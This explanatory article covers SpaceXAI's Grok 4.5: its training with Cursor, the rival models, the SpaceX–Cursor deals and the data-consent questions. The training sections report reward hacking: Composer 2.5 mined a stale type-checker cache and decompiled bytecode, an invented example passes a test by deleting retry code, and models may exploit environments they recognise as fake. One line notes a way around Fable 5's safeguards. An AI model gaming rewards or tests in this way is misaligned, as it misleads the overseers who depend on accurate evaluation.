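# Grok 4.5: SpaceXAI's First Model Trained with Cursor

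## What Grok 4.5 is, and the tools and rival models around it

Grok 4.5 is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to answer requests with text or computer code. SpaceXAI, the artificial-intelligence unit of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, released it on 8 July 2026, the same month the unit dropped its old name, xAI. SpaceXAI's announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), presents it as a model for coding, agentic tasks and knowledge work. Agentic tasks are ones the model works through in many steps with software tools, and knowledge work here means work on things like spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents. SpaceXAI trained the model jointly with Cursor, a coding startup that SpaceX had agreed in June to buy. Axios' *Scoop*, a launch-day report, describes SpaceXAI as pitching the model more as a tool for coding and agentic work than as a consumer chatbot.

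Programmers could use Grok 4.5 from the first day through Grok Build, Cursor, or SpaceXAI's API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Grok Build is SpaceXAI's coding agent. It runs in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and Grok 4.5 became its default model. Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI agents. Anysphere makes Cursor, though most people call the company Cursor too.

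Cursor had long offered its users other companies' models. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it quoted praise from customers including Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell. He reported that the model scored above 70% on CursorBench, Cursor's in-house coding test, compared with 58% for the previous version. Cursor also makes its own models, called Composer. The latest, Composer 2.5, specializes in coding, while Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* presents Grok 4.5 as the first model the company had built for more than software engineering. Cursor continued to offer Composer 2.5 alongside Grok 4.5 as a model of a different size.

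### How a coding agent fixes a bug

SpaceXAI's announcement includes a sample API request to find, fix and explain the bug in a one-line JavaScript function, `median`, which should return the middle value of a list of numbers. The function sorts the list with `a.sort()` and returns the element at position `a.length/2`. Through the API, the model returns a written answer, and the programmer still has to paste the correction into the right file and check that it works, whereas a coding agent does those steps too.

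Suppose the function is part of a larger project, and the programmer types into Grok Build that the medians are coming out wrong. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open a file by itself. It writes a request to search the project for `median`, and the software around it runs the search and sends back the result. The model then requests the file and its tests. In one test, the input is 10, 9 and 1, and the correct result is 9. The function returns nothing usable, because half the list's length is 1.5 and a list has no position 1.5.

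The model edits the line to round the position down, then requests a test run. The test fails again, this time with the answer 10. JavaScript's plain `sort` compares numbers as text, so it puts 10 before 9. The model could easily have missed this second mistake without the failed test. It edits the line again so that `sort` compares by size, and the first test passes. Another test, with 1, 2, 3 and 4, fails because the function returns 3 instead of 2.5. A list of even length has two middle values, and the function has to average them. After a third edit both tests pass, and the model writes a short summary of its changes.

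The harness is the software that ran the search, changed the file and started the tests. It gives the model its tools and standing instructions, and controls when to stop and ask a human. According to Chowdhry (2026), in *xAI*, the Grok Build harness lets the model draw up plans, edit files, run terminal commands and manage dependencies, the outside code a project relies on. The model can also hand parts of a job to subagents, further copies of the agent. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s xAI Launches ‘Grok Build,’ a Coding Agent for Developers* reports that the programmer can read and change the plan before any edit begins, and then sees every change as a diff, a view of the old lines against the new ones.

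Anthropic's harness is Claude Code and OpenAI's is Codex. A coding agent's test score reflects both the model and the harness, and the harness can make a large difference. In its Opus 4.7 release notes, Anthropic raised the older Opus 4.6's score on CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity skill, from 66.6 to 73.8. It had adjusted the settings of its harness but left the model unchanged.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word. Makers charge per million tokens, with separate rates for input and output. Agents use a lot of tokens because the harness resends the conversation so far each time it calls the model. By the third edit of `median`, the model has read the original function several times, along with the tests and both failure reports. Token counts are only roughly comparable between models. For example, Anthropic changed how it splits text for Opus 4.7, and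 the same input now produces 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before.

All of that material has to fit into the context window, the largest amount of text that a model can process in a single request. Grok 4.5's limit is 500,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that benchmarks AI models on ability, speed and cost, estimates on its *Grok 4.5* page that this is about 750 A4 pages. The `median` project would need a tiny fraction of this. A large company's code can exceed the limit, in which case the agent has to search for the relevant files and leave the rest unread.

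Reasoning effort is a setting for how much working-out a model does before it answers or takes its next step. At low effort, the agent might fix the rounding and hand back the result. At high effort, it would have a better chance of noticing all three faults before touching the file, but it would take more time and tokens. Anthropic says that lower settings on its own models respond faster and use up a subscriber's allowance more slowly. The usual scale is low, medium, high, xhigh and max. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on a later Anthropic release, lists these five levels for that company's models. Not every model has had all five. OpenAI added max only with GPT-5.6, so comparisons from July often set a Claude model at max against GPT-5.5 at xhigh.

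Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt. The three edits to `median` would count as one attempt, because the agent got from a failed test to a working function on its own, without starting over. Running the whole job five times and keeping the best result would not count. Testers sometimes run each task several times and take the average, as Anthropic did with five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in the terminal. The average still measures how often a single attempt succeeds, but it depends less on luck.

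### The rival models

Comparisons with Grok 4.5 mostly draw on six releases from the spring and early summer of 2026:

- Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic, came out on 16 April. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) covered the launch.
- GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, followed on 23 April, the date in Codersera's *GPT-5.6* (2026).
- Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic, came out on 28 May, at which point Quartz (2026) described it as the company's most capable generally available model.
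- Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, came out on 9 June, a class above the Opus models.
- GLM-5.2, from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, reached paying subscribers on 13 June and became free to download on 16 June, as Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, recorded.
- GPT-5.6, from OpenAI, went to selected partners on 26 June and to everyone on 9 July, in three versions: Sol, the flagship, Terra, for everyday work, and Luna, the fast and cheap one.

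Musk measured Grok 4.5 against Anthropic's Opus family, which by July was no longer the company's best. Anthropic had held back a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, since April because of its hacking ability. Fable 5 was the first model of that class that Anthropic judged safe for general release. It came with filters that pass requests on certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology, to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in under 5% of sessions.

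Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after it went on sale. On 12 June the US government had placed export controls on the model, after Amazon researchers found a way around some of its safeguards. Anthropic had to shut out foreign nationals, but it had no quick way to identify them, so it suspended the model for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, a week before Grok 4.5 was released. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the tightened filter caught more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. A programmer who chose Fable 5 that July would sometimes have received an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, with a notice of the switch.

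Even so, Fable 5 was the strongest model available to the public when Grok 4.5 arrived. Artificial Analysis combines the results of many tests into its Intelligence Index, and its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) puts Fable 5 first from 9 June with 60 points, four more than Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 was also in the leading group. On 7 June, two days before Fable 5 came out, it led the firm's separate Coding Index with 59.1 points to 56.7 for Opus 4.8, according to the copy in MEO Advisors' *AA Coding Index* (2026). GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, but it was the only one of the six models with open weights, so anyone could download it and run it on their own machines.

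This ranking changed one day after SpaceXAI's launch, when OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available. OpenAI had previously limited the model to a small group of partners at the US government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) accepts this procedure for the short term but opposes making it permanent. On general release, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 on the Intelligence Index, one point below Fable 5, while Terra scored 55 and Luna 51. On the same firm's Coding Agent Index, Sol in Codex scored 80, ahead of Fable 5 in Claude Code at 77.

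Not everyone who had used both models agreed with that ranking. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes the investor Matt Shumer, who found Fable 5 quite a bit better on almost every task. The two seem to have been roughly level by 9 July. SpaceXAI's launch charts, which date from the day before, compare Grok 4.5 with GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI was about to replace.

### Grok 4.3 and xAI's place in coding

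Grok 4.5's predecessor was Grok 4.3, which xAI released on 30 April 2026. Eric Jiang, an xAI developer, described it as a model for developers and businesses, emphasizing speed, low cost and tool use. The Decoder reported that it could search the web, run Python code and produce spreadsheets and slides. It had a context window of a million tokens, twice the size of Grok 4.5's, and it reasoned before every answer.

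Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) gave the model 53 points on an older version of the Intelligence Index, just above Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model cheaper than the Opus line. That score cannot be compared with the July figures. On the version in use by July, only Anthropic and OpenAI had produced models scoring 51 or above before June, so Grok 4.3 must be below 51.

Grok 4.3's clearest progress was in office work. It scored 1500 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks in finance, law and other fields. That was 321 points above the previous Grok but 276 below GPT-5.5. The test uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side will win. Under the standard Elo formula, a 276-point gap gives Grok 4.3 about a 17% chance of beating GPT-5.5.

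Grok 4.3 was weaker at coding. Vector Engineering Lab's *Grok 4.3* says the model struggled against its Chinese rivals in coding and agentic tasks, but beat every other model, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, on corporate finance and case law tests by the evaluation company Vals AI. The claim about agentic tasks is too broad, since Grok 4.3 beat at least one Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, on GDPval-AA. The claim about coding fits the other evidence. The top 13 models on the Coding Index of 7 June, which all scored at least 45.6 points, include models from three Chinese companies but none from xAI.

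xAI was also late with a tool. It opened Grok Build on 14 May 2026 as an early test version for subscribers to its $300-a-month plan, and by then, as Channel Dive pointed out, Claude Code and Codex had each been on the market for more than a year. The Decoder's *x.AI plays catch-up with Grok Build, its first terminal-based coding agent* found its functions close to what those two already offered. Grok Build even accepted the instruction files that programmers had written for other agents, which made it easier to switch.

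*xAI launches Grok Build coding agent for developers* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that Musk acknowledged xAI lagged behind Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, and that he had earlier spoken of rebuilding the company from the foundations after several co-founders left. An xAI executive told staff to bring Grok up to Claude's level across a range of tasks. More than 50 researchers and engineers had reportedly left since SpaceX acquired xAI in February, including leading figures in coding and model training.

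## April to June 2026: how SpaceX and Cursor came to train a model together

SpaceX's acquisition of xAI took effect on 2 February 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which SpaceX filed on 1 June before selling shares to the public. Musk already controlled both companies. He had founded xAI in 2023 with 11 researchers, according to *SpaceXAI* (2026), a copy of the Wikipedia article, and several of them had since left. kwokchain's *Cursor and SpaceX* (2026), an essay of 23 April, describes xAI's research leadership as "entirely hollowed out" since the merger. "Entirely" may be an exaggeration, but xAI has reportedly lost more than 50 researchers and engineers.

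Developers were leaving too. Tunguz (2026), an investor, tracked the use of xAI's models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Weekly use fell from nearly 6 trillion tokens in November 2025 to 0.6 trillion by April 2026. OpenRouter carries only part of the market, but a 90% fall is still a very bad sign.

xAI did have hardware. Its two data-center sites near Memphis, Colossus and Colossus 2, together provided about one gigawatt of computing power, and the first part of Colossus 2 had gone from construction to operation in 91 days. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI segment, which includes the social network X, spent $7.7 billion on capital investment and took in $818 million in revenue.

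Cursor had many users but too little computing hardware. It sold access to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all sold competing products, and Tunguz says this dependence squeezed its profit margins. Cursor could reduce the dependence by training its own models, but it wrote in its April post on the partnership that it had wanted to take training much further and had been "bottlenecked by compute".

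It also had records of programmers working with agents, which xAI lacked. SpaceX's filing lists prompts, rounds of revision and decisions about software design among the data it hoped to use for Grok. These records are valuable because they can show how a programmer and an agent arrived at a fix. For the `median` function, a public code repository might show only the corrected line, while a record from inside the editor can also show the programmer's complaint, the failed edits and the test results that led to the correct one.

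### The April agreement

Before the deal, xAI had reportedly been renting computing capacity to Cursor, and two senior Cursor engineers had moved to xAI, according to daily.dev's summary of a TechCrunch article. On 19 April, SpaceX and Cursor signed a compute agreement and a separate contract giving SpaceX an exclusive option to buy Cursor. Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* takes that date from the later merger filing. SpaceX announced the deal on X two days later, in a post that Pulse 2.0 (2026) reproduced.

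SpaceX could buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for their work together. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026) reports that Cursor had just been in talks to raise $2 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. The purchase price was therefore probably not far above what other investors would have paid.

According to the June filing, Cursor would receive the $10 billion if SpaceX gave up the option, or if Cursor ended it because SpaceX had seriously breached the contract. The sum consisted of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion in deferred fees for services. Not buying Cursor would therefore cost SpaceX a sixth of the purchase price, which made a purchase likely from the start.

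The June filing outlined the terms of the compute agreement. SpaceX would give Cursor time on its clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training AI models. The companies would also work together to improve existing models, including Grok, and might jointly develop new ones. Benzinga, working from the merger filing, treats these terms as undisclosed.

### Composer 2.5

In May Cursor released Composer 2.5, its strongest model before Grok 4.5 and the baseline for its later claims. Cursor built both Composer 2.5 and its predecessor, Composer 2, from Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. When reports of Cursor's use of Kimi came out in March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorized commercial partnership, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced.

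Kimi K2.5 is a mixture of experts. Most of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are in separate blocks called experts, and the model uses only a few of these for each token. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives Composer 2.5 a total of 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion, or about 3%, are active for any one token. Running the model therefore takes far less computation than its full size would suggest.

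Cursor first trained the model further on a large collection of code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted programming tasks inside a simulated copy of Cursor's harness. Cursor rewarded it for solving the task and for short, elegant output. According to The Decoder, Cursor attributes 85% of the total compute to this extra training. Presumably Moonshot's original training accounts for the rest.

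Reinforcement learning is difficult on long tasks because one attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and receive a single score at the end. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that tries to use a tool that does not exist. The model gets an error message, then makes hundreds of valid tool calls and may still finish the job. The mistake hardly changes the final score, so the model learns little from it.

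To fix this, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, in this case a reminder of which tools were available. With the hint, the model assigned a lower probability to the wrong tool and a higher one to a valid replacement. Cursor then trained the model to match those probabilities without the hint. The training penalty is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The model still received a score for the whole attempt, but it also got a precise correction.

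Training also required harder problems, because the model had begun to solve most of the existing ones. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. For one kind of task, an agent removed a feature from a working project without breaking the rest. Composer then had to rebuild the feature, and the project's tests determined the reward.

Sometimes the model earned its reward without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. In one case it found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and used it to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring agents, but may have missed others.

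The results put Composer 2.5 close to the leading models of the time:

| Test | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index (Opus in Claude Code at max, GPT-5.5 in Codex at xhigh) | 63 | 67 | 65 |
| CursorBench, rivals at their highest effort | 63.2% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| CursorBench, rivals at default effort | 63.2% | 61.6% | 59.2% |

The index is better evidence than CursorBench because Cursor did not design it. CursorBench scores also seem to shift between versions or settings, since Truell's April figure for Opus 4.7 was above 70%. Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-Bench Multilingual, a public test of software repairs in several programming languages.

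The harness also affected the scores. When Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran in Cursor's command-line tool instead of their makers' tools, both scored below Composer 2.5 on the index. Composer was trained for that environment and the other two were not, so a better model does not fully explain its lead there.

Composer 2.5 stood out for its low cost. Artificial Analysis measured an average of $0.44 per task for its faster, more expensive version, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at max effort in Claude Code. Composer 2.5 scored four points lower on the index but cost about a ninth as much.

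In the same announcement, Cursor said it was training a much larger model with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. They were training it from scratch, so it would not depend on Moonshot. The work would use the Colossus 2 cluster, which Cursor credited with a million "H100-equivalents", a measure of computing power relative to Nvidia's older H100 chip rather than a count of chips. Musk apparently said that part of Composer 2.5's training had also run there, according to BestHub's *Composer 2.5 Delivers Opus‑level Performance at One‑Tenth the Cost*, a weak secondhand source. Cursor's announcement mentions the cluster only in connection with the larger model.

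### The share listing, the purchase and the new name

SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June. SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) describes a plan to sell 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, which would raise about $75 billion. Four days after trading began, SpaceX announced that it was using its option to buy Cursor. *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), a press release from Cursor's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis, describes an all-stock deal that the companies expected to complete in the third quarter.

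The option fixed the price at $60 billion and left the number of shares open. SpaceX would divide that amount by its average share price over the seven trading days before completion. This protected Cursor's owners from a fall in the shares while they waited. Fortune (2026) reported that the share price peaked at $211 within days of the listing and had dropped by roughly half by early August. A lower price meant that SpaceX had to issue more shares, at the expense of its existing shareholders.

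Cursor and SpaceX were still separate companies throughout the training of Grok 4.5, working together under the April contract. The purchase closed on 14 August, according to a regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). Cursor also announced the completion. Grok 4.5 had come out more than five weeks earlier. The Information correctly called Cursor a "soon-to-be subsidiary" that week, while Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* prematurely described the model as the first release since SpaceX acquired Cursor.

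SpaceX probably wanted Cursor's staff as well as its data and customers. Before the merger agreement, some shareholders who worked for Cursor signed what the filing calls revest agreements, which companies commonly use to make part of a payout depend on staying in the job. xAI had good reason to worry about staff leaving.

The name SpaceXAI came in gradually, so sources give different dates for it. SpaceX used it in its 21 April post about Cursor. On 6 May Musk wrote that xAI would no longer exist as a separate company and that its products would carry the SpaceXAI name (Republic World, *Musk Says xAI Will Be Dissolved as Separate Company*). The company's X account announced the change on 6 July, according to Gizmodo (2026), two days before the release of Grok 4.5.

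### Renting out Colossus

Musk made his 6 May statement in reply to a post about SpaceX's separate agreement to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, whose coding models SpaceX was trying to match. He said that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and that "no one set off my evil detector". He added that he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, as quoted in Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* (2026).

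According to the June filing, however, the capacity leased to Anthropic is spread across both sites. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026. SpaceX also said it was training a model called Grok-5 at Colossus 2. It was therefore sharing that site with Anthropic, though it maintained that it had enough capacity for both.

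On 5 June SpaceX signed a similar contract with Google. According to Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026), it covers about 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, with a lower fee while capacity builds up. That is around $8,400 per GPU each month, more than twice the roughly $3,800 Anthropic pays. Newer chips might explain some of the difference.

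Together the two contracts could bring in about $26 billion a year. In 2025, SpaceX's whole AI segment had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of about $6.4 billion. Sean Cray, an analyst at the credit-rating firm Moody's, argues that the leases give the segment a way to make money even if Grok does not catch up (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*).

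They also put a price on every chip SpaceX keeps for itself. At Anthropic's rate, a training run that occupied 100,000 GPUs for three months would cost about $1.15 billion in lost rent, not counting electricity or salaries. Axios raised this choice between renting and training when Grok 4.5 came out, noting that SpaceXAI had trained it on the same computing capacity it was leasing to competitors. As its own needs grow, SpaceXAI may have to give up some of the rent or some of the training.

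SpaceX can end either contract with 90 days' notice, although Anthropic's had to run for three months first. That is a long notice period for this industry, since Grok 4.5 was released only 78 days after the Cursor partnership was announced. Anthropic and Google can use the clause too, and Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that they could leave if they found cheaper capacity elsewhere.

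For the time being, Anthropic's rent brought in a lot of money. SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, overtaking revenue from Starlink, its satellite internet business (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). That total also includes Cursor and Grok, but three months of Anthropic's full fee would come to $3.75 billion, about half the total.

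## May to July 2026: how Grok 4.5 was trained

On 25 May 2026, five weeks after SpaceX and Cursor signed their agreement, Musk wrote on X that a model he called V9-Medium had finished training. This 1.5-trillion-parameter model became the base of Grok 4.5. According to the copy of the post on the site Backlist, supplementary training had included "a lot of Cursor data", fine-tuning was under way, and reinforcement learning would begin in a few days. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) gave mid-June as the release target, which the companies missed by about three weeks.

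Musk evidently meant that the base model had "finished training". A base model can continue a piece of text but is not yet much use as an agent. The later stages of training matter a lot for a model like Grok 4.5, and they are where Cursor contributed most.

### The base model

Musk had said in an earlier post, summarized by the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, that V9-Medium was three times the size of the previous base model, V8, which had about 0.5 trillion parameters. V8 ran on Nvidia's Hopper chips, while xAI optimized V9 for the newer Blackwell generation. Artificial Analysis (2026) repeats Musk's figures for the finished product and describes Grok 4.5 as three times larger than its predecessor.

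SpaceXAI says it used tens of thousands of GB300s, which are Blackwell chips. Truell put the figure at more than 100,000 GPUs at a Cursor conference in June, according to 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹* (2026), a Chinese report on the event. He may have been counting chips used for only part of the training.

Grok 4.5 is a mixture of experts, like Kimi K2.5, the model Composer 2.5 is built on. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The model combines their outputs, giving more weight to the higher-scoring experts. Although each token uses only a few experts, all 1.5 trillion parameters have to be in memory.

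SpaceXAI and Cursor have not published how many parameters are active for each token, so the total parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation training took. A standard estimate for pretraining is six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure under EU rules, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. If 3% of the parameters were active, as in Kimi K2.5, training on 10 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations; if 10% were active, it would take about 9 × 10²⁴. The companies also have not published the number of experts or the exact number of tokens.

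In pretraining, the model reads text and predicts each next token. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.11 if the model gave that token a 90% chance, and 2.3 if it gave it a 10% chance. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average penalty.

According to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), the text came from public sources, SpaceXAI itself and other parties whose data it had the rights to use, with a pretraining cutoff of January 2026. SpaceXAI removed duplicates, scored the data for quality and selected material by subject. Duplicates are a particular problem with code because programmers often copy whole projects. Training on the same file hundreds of times wastes computation and may lead the model to reproduce it word for word. Musk had named data quality as a weakness of V8, so the cleaning may have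 mattered as much as the extra parameters, but SpaceXAI has not published a comparison of their separate effects.

### What Cursor's data added

Musk had earlier posted that V9 was showing excellent results before any of Cursor's data was added. The data was therefore very likely added after the main pretraining run, in the stage the model card calls midtraining. Midtraining normally uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but on a smaller dataset chosen for particular skills.

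Cursor describes its contribution as "trillions of tokens" covering users' interactions with codebases and software tools. The data included existing software and records of developers working with agents. It also accidentally included an old snapshot of Cursor's own codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* is the closest thing to a list of what the data contained. It allows the company to store and train on codebase data, prompts, code snippets and editor actions from users who have turned off Privacy Mode, though Cursor may have used only some of this data for Grok 4.5.

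The size is also hard to interpret, because a harness resends the conversation at every step. Suppose an agent works for 50 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens. The session contains 100,000 tokens of distinct text, but the requests to the model add up to 2.55 million tokens. If Cursor counted each session once, two trillion tokens would be 20 million sessions of this length. If it counted every request, they would be fewer than 800,000 sessions. Cursor has not explained how it counted.

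Even the smaller number would mean a large supply of the step-by-step records that public code repositories lack. A model trained to predict the next token in these records also learns to predict what an agent does after a failed test.

The records also include users' reactions. A developer who undoes an edit, or complains that a simple rename has changed a formula, flags a mistake without meaning to produce training data. ZenML's *Scaling Model Training Through Recursive Self-Improvement and Agent-Driven Research Automation*, a summary of a talk by Lee Robinson of Cursor, describes how Cursor turns these reactions and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into better training data.

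Agent sessions contain many mistakes, and next-token prediction teaches those too unless somebody filters or labels them. Many sessions must also have run on Claude or GPT models, which Cursor had long sold, so some of the text in Cursor's records came from SpaceXAI's competitors. The two launch announcements do not cover how the companies dealt with either problem.

### Anonymization and consent

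The model card calls the Cursor data "anonymized" but doesn't explain the method. Anonymizing code is difficult because customer names can appear in test files and passwords in settings files.

A later break-in showed that Cursor had cleaned such records imperfectly. An attacker had copied agent traces, the step-by-step records of sessions, from storage that Cursor shared with Fireworks, a supplier that helped it train and run models. Cursor said in *An update on our recent security incident* (November 2026) that the traces were mostly from 2025 and that it had permission to train on them. A small number still contained credentials, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. Cursor did not connect these traces with Grok 4.5, and it may have cleaned that model's training data more thoroughly.

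Cursor promises not to train on customers' data while Privacy Mode is on. More than half of its users had the setting on, according to a passage from its security page that a user quoted in the Cursor forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*. That could leave nearly half whose data Cursor could use for training. In another forum thread, *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.5!*, one user reports turning the setting off in the hope of improving future versions of Grok and Composer. Other users allowed training by mistake, including Martisiute (2026), who describes doing so in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*.

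It is less clear whether these users had agreed to train another company's model. Cursor's policy permits it to "train our models", and Cursor describes Grok 4.5 as one of its own. But SpaceX did not own Cursor until August. As of February 2026, Cursor's entry in Slack's app directory stated that data from users without Privacy Mode was "never for third-party training". If Grok 4.5 is SpaceXAI's model, its training appears to conflict with that promise. The entry is only a short questionnaire for people installing an add-on, so it may not have the force of Cursor's terms of service.

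Cursor revised its privacy overview around the time of the launch. In June, it still stated in a footnote that it would not share prompts and usage data with model providers for accounts created before 15 October 2025. By 15 July, Cursor had removed the footnote and added SpaceXAI to the providers whose documentation users should consult, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies. The removal is weak evidence about what went into training, because the footnote was attached to a sentence about data that goes to a provider when a user selects its model.

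In *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving*, the blogger onyxdigital rightly complains that the companies never disclosed what the data contained or whether it included data from paying business customers. Users could opt out through Privacy Mode, at least if they knew about it, though the post treats whether an opt-out existed as an open question.

In October, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported a related worry inside Cursor. The worry arose from the development of Grok Bot, a personal agent released in August, so it doesn't directly concern Grok 4.5.

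### Joint training or supplemental data

Cursor says it trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. The model card also presents the model as coming from both companies, but a footnote to Cursor's name mentions only "supplemental training using anonymized Cursor workflow data", meant to improve coding and agentic performance. The footnote could be read to mean that Cursor only supplied data.

SpaceX used the stronger wording in June, saying it had been jointly training a model for several months, according to Stockopedia's *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals*. The agreement was only eight weeks old then. Either the work had started earlier, which is possible because xAI was already renting computing capacity to Cursor, or "several months" overstated the time. In *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, Gergely goes further than either company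 and calls the model "built by Cursor".

That is probably too strong, since V9 was the successor to xAI's own V8 and was already producing good results without Cursor's data. But the footnote leaves out Cursor's work on the training itself. Cursor describes in detail how its engineers and agents built practice problems for reinforcement learning. Most likely SpaceXAI made the base model, and the two companies worked together on the later training. "Supplemental" fairly describes when the data was added, but it understates the amount, which was trillions of tokens.

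### From a specification to a reward

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples of good answers, came after midtraining. xAI had a team of several hundred experts training Grok in subjects from finance to science, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). Jack Garabedian, an engineer from Starlink, replaced Diego Pasini as the team's leader on 8 June. Reinforcement learning should have been under way by then under Musk's timetable.

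Reinforcement learning needs tasks with some way to score the result. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* explains that these are scarce because developers have to construct most of them from scratch, whereas pretraining could draw on the whole internet. SpaceXAI used hundreds of thousands of them. For the tasks Cursor contributed, engineers specified a problem and how to verify a solution. Large groups of agents then built, tested and refined an environment for it, which is a simulated workplace with files, tools and a scoring program. Cursor says that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

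In an invented example, an engineer writes that an online shop's billing program sometimes charges customers twice when the bank is slow to reply. The model must find the cause and fix it. A test then checks the fix by replaying 10,000 orders and looking for double charges.

The agents write the shop's program, including the fault, and a fake bank that delays some replies and loses some requests. They confirm that the faulty program fails the test and that a proper repair passes. Then they look for ways to cheat, and one agent finds that the program also passes if the code for retrying payments is deleted. This stops double charges, but when the bank loses a request, the customer is never charged. The agents change the test to require exactly one charge per order.

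The model now makes eight attempts. Six fail the test and score zero, and the other two pass and earn 0.8 each. SpaceXAI also used model-based grading, in which another model scores the work. In this example, the grading model can award up to 0.2 more for a correct explanation of the fault. It gives one passing attempt the full 0.2 and the other 0.1, for totals of 1.0 and 0.9.

The average over the eight attempts is about 0.24. One common training method compares each attempt with this average. The two successes are 0.76 and 0.66 above it, so the model becomes more likely to repeat their steps. The six failures are 0.24 below it, so the model becomes less likely to repeat theirs. SpaceXAI has not published its formula.

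This method also needs hard tasks. If the model solves a task 95% of the time, all eight attempts will pass about two-thirds of the time. Every attempt then gets the same score, and the model learns nothing. Cursor says it designed many of the problems so that even leading models would fail them. But the tasks can't be too hard either. At a success rate of 2%, all eight attempts fail 85% of the time, and the model again learns nothing.

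Loopholes like the deleted retry code are a serious problem in practice. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that a model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and then tries tricks that earn more reward in the fake one. He was speaking about Composer, but the risk applies to any model trained this way. An environment therefore has to resemble a real user's computer as closely as possible. Using agents to build the environments allows for far more of them, but fewer people look closely at each one.

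### Attempts that run for hours

Some of Grok 4.5's practice attempts ran for many hours. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the system waits for every attempt in a batch to finish before it updates the model, and chips that finish early sit idle. Musk expected the reinforcement learning stage to start at the end of May, and Truell said on 16 June that the training goals had been met, so the main run may have lasted about three weeks. If each batch had taken six hours, such a system would have made at most 84 updates in that time.

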